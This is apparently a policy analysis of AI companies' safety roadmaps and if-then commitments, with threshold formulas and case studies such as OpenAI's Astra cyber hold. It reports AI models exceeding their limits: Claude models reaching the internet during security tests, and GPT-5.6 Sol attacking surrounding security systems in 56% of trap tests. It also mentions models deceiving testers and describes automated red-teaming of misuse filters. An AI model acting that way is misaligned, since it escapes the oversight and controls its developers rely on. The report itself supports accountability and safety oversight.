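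Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce emissions on fixed dates, as they do earnings, and that independent monitors pay particular attention to targets that disappear. A plan duty could go a little further and require a company to publish a final result for every target it has set, including those it has replaced.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The closest thing to a dated pathway in AI is the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a public list of safety goals, each with a target date. Anthropic introduced it in February 2026 in a rewrite of its if-then policy, partly to make up for dropping an implied promise to pause. The company logs every change to the goals and archives the earlier wording in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

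Most of the goals describe work to finish by a date and don't set a level that a measured quantity must reach, so they resemble the actions in a climate plan more than its targets. The roadmap describes the company's protections as of 22 February 2026, which serves somewhat like a base year, but it has no final target comparable to net zero.

The table gives the position after the log's latest entries, which date from 19 October 2026.

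| Goal | First date | Changed date | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Logged as complete on 2 April, with two projects under way | Anthropic |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal | Anthropic |
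| Complete phase 1 of a prototype secure working environment (set in April) | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security | Anthropic |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | None | Logged as complete on 8 July | Anthropic |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output (set in April) | 30 September 2026 | None | Broadly achieved in full | Anthropic |
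| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | None, but wording changed on 10 July | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October | Anthropic |
| Build a method of attacking its own misuse filters that outperforms its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Automate investigations of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | None | Still due | – |
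| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | None | Still due | – |
| Make a wide range of security improvements ("Leveling up across the board") | 1 July 2027 | None, but scope widened on 19 October | Still due | – |
| Publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies (set in October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Still due | – |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not (set in October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Still due | – |

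Seven goals have run their course. Anthropic counts six of them as achieved and has retired the other. It has moved one date.

That date was for the secure working environment. Anthropic wanted to know how the company would have to work if the world's best-resourced attackers were targeting it, and how much productivity it would lose. The prototype was to simulate isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. Phase 1 was to include an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

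On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed phase 1 by four and a half months. It wanted to use the resources for the "Leveling up" goal, which it thought would do more for safety. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. The May version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026), gave 15 September as one of the new dates, although the log gave 30 September. The company corrected the error in July.

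In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments to test the productivity cost, drawn up an inventory of controls and begun putting them into use. It had not focused on physical security. "Broadly achieved" is a fair verdict for phase 1, which strictly required only an inventory and an analysis, but would be generous for the original project.

### The red-teaming test and the retired alignment goal

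Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In February Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could build a red-teaming method that would defeat its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as its bug bounty does.

The company built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. The bounties covered eight test questions and three generations of filter, which gives 24 comparisons. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks to months.

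This is the strongest result on the roadmap, because Anthropic could have failed the test. But the comparison covers only biological weapons filters, while the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. Beating the best submission on each question is also a narrower achievement than finding everything that hundreds of people found between them. And the result measures only how well Anthropic can find weaknesses, while the public is safer only once the company fixes them.

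The alignment goal ended less clearly. Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the document up to date and to check a sample of its training data against it. It also promised to assess its models' behaviour, partly with interpretability (methods for examining a model's internal workings), and to test those assessments thoroughly on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

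Anthropic reports that it did much of this but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. In February it had expressed high confidence in the parts of the alignment assessments that did not depend on interpretability, which on a natural reading include those tests. It also stopped running the training-data check routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may be sensible, but an outsider can't tell whether the check was redundant or just not sensitive enough.

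A strict grader would have recorded a partial miss on 1 October. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days later, and alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without its own dated goal. The company still plans to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Until July, the 90 days ran from the internal update. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it can give the company more time to update the public version.

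A rule against weakening goals would have to cover changes like these. Still, anyone can read the old wording, the new wording and Anthropic's reasons. Most of the 320 companies whose climate targets disappeared provided much less.

The log does not yet cover an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives what he calls an early outline of possible legislation on several subjects, including embedded evaluators and the pace of development, the subjects of the two policy goals. The December goal is more specific. It is for a proposal on how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. If Anthropic counts the essay towards either goal, it should explain how the essay meets that goal's terms.

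### Dates that rest on a forecast

Three of the roadmap's original goals had a target date of 1 January 2027, and all but one of the others were due earlier. These dates match Anthropic's forecast that its systems could plausibly, "as soon as early 2027", fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It is concerned about this in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027.

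"Plausible as soon as" describes the early end of a range of dates, and a safety plan should aim to have safeguards ready by then. If the company planned for the median date in its forecast instead, the capability would have an even chance of arriving before the safeguards were due.

The broadest security goal, "Leveling up across the board", does not fit this schedule. It is meant to harden the company's internal systems against theft of model weights and tampering with training, but it isn't due until 1 July 2027. Anthropic doesn't include it in the list of what it expects to have finished when automated research becomes plausible. If the capability arrives at the early end of the forecast, this work could still be unfinished months later. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the company expected to make significant progress during 2026.

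Safeguard dates therefore need more frequent review than climate targets. The case for net zero around 2050 depends on a physical relationship that changes little from year to year. Forecasts of AI capabilities can change within months, and if a capability is expected sooner, the safeguard dates should move earlier too. The May and October versions of Anthropic's roadmap both contain the words "early 2027". A plan duty could require each company to publish the forecast behind its dates and to reconsider the dates whenever it changes the forecast.

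### What a late safeguard costs

A company that cuts its emissions late adds to the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere. In the ten-year example, each year of delay adds another 25 units, whatever other companies do.

A late safeguard does no harm in itself. The delay matters only if the capability arrives first and the company goes ahead anyway. The length of time without protection is then:

gap = date the safeguard is ready − date the capability arrives

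If the result is negative, there is no gap. Suppose that a safeguard due on 1 January is not ready until 1 July. If the company's models reach the capability in October, the delay does no harm. If they reach it on 1 March, the company has a dangerous model without adequate protection for four months. A thief who succeeds once in that time can copy the weights, and finishing the safeguard in July will not get them back.

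The expected cost also grows differently. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the 24 months after the safeguard's due date, and the safeguard is *s* months late, with *s* no more than 24. The chance that the capability arrives first is *s* ÷ 24. If it does, the average gap is *s* ÷ 2 months, so:

expected gap = (*s* ÷ 24) × (*s* ÷ 2) = *s*² ÷ 48 months

A six-month delay gives the capability a 25% chance of arriving first and an expected gap of 0.75 months. A twelve-month delay raises these to 50% and three months. Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the expected gap, whereas doubling the wait in the emissions example doubles the excess. The exact ratio assumes that all arrival dates are equally likely, but an extra month of delay is more dangerous later in the period when the capability might appear than at its start.

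A safeguard plan has no equivalent of a carbon budget. Warming depends on total emissions, so an emitter that starts late can make up for it with deeper cuts. A developer that leaves a dangerous model exposed in March cannot compensate with unusually strong security in August.

A developer can delay the capability, an option that an emitter lacks. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Two months later, Anthropic postponed the start of its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as willing to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our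 safety and security progress by January".

That delay was a separate decision, as the roadmap contains no promise to wait. Anthropic's policy refers to the roadmap at the threshold for automated research, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the company commits only to pursue the relevant goals. It could reach the threshold without meeting them and carry on.

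### Whether the dates change what the company does

Anthropic hopes its public goals will act as a "forcing function", meaning that a published date will make people in many departments coordinate and prioritise the work. It believes its earlier if-then policy worked this way when the company was preparing its current protections against biological and chemical misuse.

The record so far gives this claim some support. Anthropic finished the red-teaming system almost three months early, although it had been only moderately confident of success. Its work on verifying model outputs led it to digitally sign all model outputs sent internally, and the signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

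But several completed goals were easy. Anthropic had said it was highly confident that it could launch a project and write an internal report, for example. When the secure environment competed with other security work for resources, Anthropic let its date slip. It was probably right to put the more useful work first, but a date that moves when priorities change puts little pressure on a company to finish the work. Anthropic also declined to set a new dated goal for data retention because it said other internal processes would be enough. If so, outsiders need another way to see whether that work gets done.

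Events outside the roadmap seem to have led Anthropic to reassign more staff than the roadmap has. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security tests. At the end of August it announced that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Mathur reports that in November it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work to meet a higher standard before training its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the November decision. Managers may well have used the roadmap to decide what these people should work on, but nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done without published dates. The "Leveling up" goal, due in July 2027, will be a better test of their effect because it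 is large and spans many teams.

A forcing function also needs a penalty for failure. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic says falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but also that the goals are not hard commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suspects that Anthropic keeps the goals out of the main policy because it updates them so often. If the only penalty is reputational, the fate of the 2020 climate targets is discouraging. But Anthropic attracts much closer scrutiny than a typical company with an emissions target, and its public log makes a missed date easier to notice.

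Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still think the roadmap is valuable. Its concrete near-term goals let outsiders judge whether the company's plans are realistic, while the previous policy referred to higher safety standards without defining them or explaining in any detail how the company would reach them.

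The objection is strongest where a goal depends on judgement. Anthropic's "Leveling up" goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. To check this, a reviewer would need to see the whole list and know what share counts as a strong majority. Some redaction is reasonable, since a complete list of unfinished security work would help attackers. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. These readers can challenge an overly generous assessment of whether the goal was met, but all of them have a role in the company or its governance.

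According to Anthropic's policy log, the trust has been able to request external review of the company's Risk Reports since April 2026. These reports are its regular public assessments of the danger from its models. The change does not mention the roadmap. A third party also checks each year whether the company has followed the main procedures in its policy, but this check does not assess whether it has met a particular goal.

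Some remedies would take little effort. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which an auditor could check without seeing sensitive technical details. Drafters could also turn some goals into measured targets. For the monitoring goal, they could specify the share of critical development work that the company records and analyses, with one level due by the first date and a higher one by the next. Measured results would also be easier for outsiders to verify. An outside evaluator with access to the filters and the bounty submissions could rerun the 24 red-teaming comparisons. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to employees'.

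## Writing an if-then commitment and setting its trigger early enough

Anthropic's roadmap has dates but no promise to stop if the work is late. An if-then commitment includes that promise, and it has to work even when the forecast behind the dates is wrong. Its drafter has to specify the harm, the capability that would enable it, the test and how often to run it, the safeguard, what stops if the safeguard is missing, and who decides.

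Three frameworks illustrate the choices: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Harm and capability

A drafter starts with the harm because it determines which capabilities matter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Google and OpenAI also cover cyberattacks, and Google adds large-scale manipulation. The drafter should also say how large the harm must be. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

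The companies describe the capability to help make more familiar weapons in similar terms. OpenAI's "High" threshold, which METR reproduces, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. Google's is giving people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's is whether a model can "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Someone still has to interpret "meaningful", "severe" and "significantly" to decide whether a model has reached these thresholds.

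The baselines are clearer. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from comparing its model with rivals' latest models instead.

Some thresholds are more exact. Anthropic will treat its automated research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will do the same if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into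 one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

A description can be exact without containing a number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's "Critical" cyber threshold in terms of something an observer could watch a model do: given suitable tools and access, the model can, without human direction, find new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them.

### The test and its timetable

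Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, though it may skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the case for its safety. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external use.

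A drafter should require tests at least every few months and before each new stage of use. A developer that tests only before release may already have a dangerous model on its servers, where thieves could steal it and employees could misuse it. If it tests only on fixed dates, it may release a model between them. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 covered the timing of tests, and seven promised to draw out a model's full abilities.

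The commitment need not name a particular test. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. Instead, it required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. A law could similarly put the burden of proof on the developer and let the tests improve.

### The safeguard

For models that reach its weapons and cyber thresholds, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which takes a level from RAND's security scale and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google is less definite about other safeguards and may decide on them only when a model reaches the threshold. That leaves outsiders little to check beforehand, and if the company has also put off developing the safeguards, it will have to pause or go ahead without them.

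Anthropic used to list the controls that future models would need but found this "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For familiar chemical and biological weapons, the argument is that neither access to the product nor theft of the model's weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard will stay useful longer than a list of controls, but it gives great power to whoever judges the argument.

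A drafter can limit that power by setting a measurable threshold for the safeguard as well as for the capability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend pairing the two thresholds in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For instance, if a model exceeds a set score on a biology test, the developer's filters might have to stop a set share of attacks by expert testers.

### What stops, and who decides

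A hold stops training or deployment until the required safeguard is in place. The companies' commitments differ most on the hold.

| Company | What a missing safeguard stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deployment at the "High" level; at "Critical", safeguards are due during development too | Management, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google | External deployment and, for AI research and misalignment risks, high-risk internal deployment | "The appropriate governance function" |
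| Anthropic | Development and deployment, but only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes how OpenAI divides roles. OpenAI adds that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

Google states that missing deployment safeguards do not stop further development. Weak security for model weights could stop it, but Google can accept less security than it recommends, for example because other companies apply the same level to similar models. A careless rival could therefore lower Google's standard.

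Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, and makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have strong protections. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. Outsiders can't verify much of this because the conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. When a comparison with rivals' risks is a major part of a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. This check is useful because competition makes that argument the most tempting one to use.

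### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

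| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can copy methods from older industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and many promised to develop safeguards without specifying them.

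The scores are weak evidence of how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues assessed what each company had written, not what it did, and looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was. Much of the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic and Google have also revised their frameworks since, so the ranking may be out of date. The low scores matter more to someone drafting a plan duty, because a law that only requires companies to follow their own frameworks would give a regulator very little to enforce. The peer ceiling suggests that a legislator could ask for much more without inventing anything.

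### Calculating the early-warning threshold

A developer needs to start building a safeguard before a model becomes dangerous. How long before depends on three numbers:

- *T*, the months it takes for the measured capability to double;
- *E*, the months between tests;
- *L*, the lead time, which is how many months the safeguard takes to build once work starts.

In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level when the developer tests it. The developer discovers that it has passed that level at the next test, *E* months later, and then needs *L* months to build the safeguard. By that time the capability has doubled (*L* + *E*) ÷ *T* times. To keep it from passing the danger level before the safeguard is ready, the developer must set:

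warning level = danger level ÷ 2^((*L* + *E*) ÷ *T*)

Suppose the capability doubles every four months, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguard takes six months to build. Testing and building can then take nine months in total, during which the capability doubles 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times and so grows by a factor of 2^2.25, or about 4.8. If the danger level is a time horizon of 40 hours, work on the safeguard must start when the horizon reaches 8.4 hours. If the capability doubles every seven months instead, it grows by a factor of about 2.4, and work can start at 16.4 hours.

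| Doubling time (months) | Time between tests (months) | Lead time (months) | Divisor | Warning level for a 40-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 8.4 hours |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 16.4 hours |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3.4 | 11.9 hours |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8.0 | 5.0 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 13.5 | 3.0 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 0 (already built) | 1.7 | 23.8 hours |

Cutting a month from the interval between tests helps as much as cutting a month from building time. However, Anthropic moved from three-monthly to six-monthly assessments in 2024 because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In the example, the same change would raise the divisor from 4.8 to 8, so the developer would have to start work at 5 hours instead of 8.4.

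The doubling time is a forecast, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. If a drafter assumes seven months and the true figure is four, the buffer provides about five months instead of nine, and the safeguard could be almost four months late. If the drafter assumes four months and the true figure is seven, the safeguard is ready at least six months early, which wastes some money but leaves nobody exposed. Using the fastest growth rate that seems plausible is therefore safer.

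### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly. Suppose a developer's current model has a time horizon of 8.3 hours, just under the warning level of 8.4. If the next release brings a fivefold gain, its horizon will be 41.5 hours, past the danger level before anyone has started on the safeguard. The smaller buffer, which uses a divisor of 2.4, fails with a 2.5-fold gain.

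A drafter could allow for such a jump by multiplying the divisor by five, to about 24, which would lower the warning level to 1.7 hours. If models have already passed that level, the developer has to start building the safeguard now. A drafter who keeps the smaller divisor must rely on a test before each release and a hold of up to six months while the developer builds the safeguard. The buffer makes a long hold less likely, but the hold protects the public if a jump exceeds the buffer.

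The other main assumption is that danger rises with the measured score. A quiz scored out of 100% is unsuitable because the score cannot keep doubling. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants shared capability limits based on perplexity and other tests. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become more dangerous through those techniques without getting any closer to a perplexity limit.

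Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes looking for "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability. For example, a model might have to be good at diagnosing failed experiments before it could guide a novice through a whole biological project. Standards bodies would agree on a list of these capabilities, and companies would use it in place of their own differing thresholds. This would help where no single score tracks the danger, but the components would give warning only if they appear well before the complete ability.

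Google already has "alert thresholds", designed to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. As described, they allow for the time between tests but not for the lead time, so the divisor in the example would be 1.7 instead of 4.8. Google may have more time than this suggests, since Google DeepMind (2025) reports applying some safeguards before models reach the critical levels. But if a model sets off an alert and Google judges it still far from the critical level, the company may respond by moving the alert threshold.

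Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer based on the scale of a model. The company dropped it in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It had also found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. This is a serious objection to treating the formula as precise, but a weaker reason to have no number, because any decision about when to start work implies some view of *T* and *L*. Published estimates are much easier for others to challenge, and for the company to correct, than a promise to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

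### How these commitments break down

A threshold is too vague if informed people can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has reached it. Pistillo cites British government guidance that recommends thresholds on which "multiple observers" with the same information would agree. Anthropic's automated research threshold is detailed, but it has had trouble meeting that standard. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. Both changes may be reasonable, but they show that the earlier wording left room for interpretation.

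Vague safeguards cause the same problem. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the company's misuse safeguards "fine directions" but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. A developer could build every safeguard it promised and still not know whether it could lift the hold.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of a large underestimate low. In the example with a four-month doubling time, a test that finds only half of a model's ability leaves the developer five months instead of nine. One sign of an underestimate is that a model's score rises sharply when someone else tests it or when the method changes.

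In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025), METR's policy director, argues that a developer has to give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails, because the limit of its ability is unknown until then. Such tasks are becoming difficult to write. METR built research tasks that take experts eight hours, and models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter expects developers to rely less on the argument that a model cannot do something dangerous and more on evidence that their controls would stop it from doing so.

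The third way to fail is to promise a safeguard that nobody can build yet. Painter says that if a model could automate AI research, its developer might need to protect it from theft by states, or show that the model can be controlled or is aligned with human intentions. Some of this may not be technically possible today. Even weaker security can be too much for a small company. One person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean halting the company's work and moving all 30 employees to security.

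Nobody can then supply a value for *L* in the formula, so no warning level is known to be early enough. Taken literally, the commitment becomes a pause of unknown length. Painter thinks developers will quite likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival has crossed them. The earliest proposals therefore contained an escape clause. A developer could continue if it believed that the risk was already intolerably high and that stopping would make matters worse. It would have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention and be open with its staff and the public.

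Google and Anthropic instead make recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could fully automate AI research, Google recommends security at Level 4, two steps above the baseline for its weapons threshold, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic recommends roughly the same level and says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Williams and Freund, like Painter, prefer this honesty to a promise that a company would not keep. Painter hopes that governments will enforce the limits once companies admit that competition prevents them from doing so alone.

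It can still be worth naming a safeguard that hasn't yet been met. Painter has seen these policies lead companies to hire more security staff, because managers realise that security could one day limit how fast they develop models. Unlike a voluntary policy, a law can also bind competitors at the same time. A drafter should therefore keep the requirement and the hold, and add research milestones so that outsiders can see whether anyone is working on the problem.

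A missing hold is the easiest failure to find on paper. A company that promises only to assess, review or develop something after a model reaches the threshold hasn't promised to stop. In practice, this failure shows up as a positive test followed by new studies and safeguards but no change to the release date. The company can fix it by writing down which activity stops and what evidence allows it to resume. It can still keep an exception for emergencies if it names the person who may use it and requires them to explain why.

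### Would older thresholds already have stopped development?

Some critics apply the if-then idea retroactively. They imagine that in 2020 a company had promised to pause if an AI model appeared to deceive people or to feign agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. The critics argue that companies should act as if they had made such promises, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards. They think a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it's unclear whether the system has crossed the line.

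The usual reply is that people understood the early thresholds poorly. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger protections once a model had certain abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic changed that threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation. It said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities did not require the stronger protections. Painter likewise came to worry more about automated AI research than about models that spread by themselves.

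The reply is sound for particular thresholds. Deceiving a tester in an artificial scenario doesn't show that a model could cause a catastrophe. Anyone who writes a hypothetical 2020 commitment today also knows which behaviours have appeared since and can choose them as thresholds. A commitment actually made in 2020 might have named something that still hasn't happened.

But a company that just wanted to carry on would give the same reply. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from sensible revision. The timing of a change is useful evidence, because a company gains much more from raising a threshold when a model is about to cross it than when its models are nowhere near it. A plan duty could therefore let companies revise a threshold without approval, provided they publish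 their reasons, until a model reaches the early-warning level. After that, they would need the regulator's approval to raise it.

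## What AI developers did when thresholds came within reach

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made seven notable public decisions to add safeguards, pause training or hold back a model because of severe risks. Written thresholds prompted three of them, security incidents prompted two, and a new judgement by the company prompted the other two.

| Date | Company and model | What the company did | Time involved | Main prompt |
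|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Released it with stronger protections | No delay announced | Written threshold, applied as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Released it with "High" biology safeguards | No delay announced | Written threshold, applied as a precaution |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI, latest models | Paused some training | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Incident, later reinforced by a threshold |
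| August–September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Delayed parts of development and release | 25 days from first warning to "Critical" designation | Written threshold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, most capable models | Paused training, evaluation and tool use | 11 days | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved a planned October release | No end date given | Fresh judgement after testing |
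| November 2026 | Anthropic, next frontier model | Postponed pre-training | At least six weeks | Fresh judgement |

### The biology thresholds of 2025

Once a model reached Anthropic's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections or a pause. According to Williams and Freund, these protections include filters, access controls and stronger security.

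Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. The company said it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for those protections, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models.

OpenAI did much the same two months later. Its framework required safeguards before it released any model with "High" biological capability. It also committed the company to start work on these safeguards once a model seemed likely to reach that level, even without a formal finding. In June 2025 OpenAI outlined the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a browser and other tools. OpenAI treated the model as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

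These are the best examples so far of if-then commitments working as intended. Both companies acted before they had proof that a threshold had been met, and both had started building safeguards early enough to have them ready at release. However, neither had to choose between its commitment and a launch date. The cases show that companies will declare a threshold met, or possibly met, when they have already done the expensive work of building safeguards, but they are little evidence of what a company would do if its safeguards were six months away.

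### Astra and the "Critical" cyber threshold

OpenAI came closer to that situation with Astra. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard when it adopted the framework, and it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

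In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, on 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion the company had reached the night before. Evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, and expert assessments were consistent with these results.

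OpenAI paused part of its work on the Astra model, namely internal activities that did not meet stricter controls such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model could act as an agent, including during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

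By 1 September the evidence was stronger, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it escaped from a hardened browser to run commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

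On the same day, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to extract forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters provide another layer of protection. OpenAI also set traps to test whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the public product, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

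OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features at first. A wider group of defenders would get access later.

The written threshold seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. OpenAI had a named level to check its results against, disclosed its doubt within a day and paused some work before it had proof. It also delayed the release, although Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

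But the wording of the hold gave OpenAI a way to keep working almost immediately because, read literally, the hold lasts only until the company has "specified" an adequate standard. On 7 August OpenAI announced stricter controls, and it could then argue that any work meeting them could continue. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it gives no number. OpenAI was therefore setting the standard, meeting it and judging the result within a few weeks.

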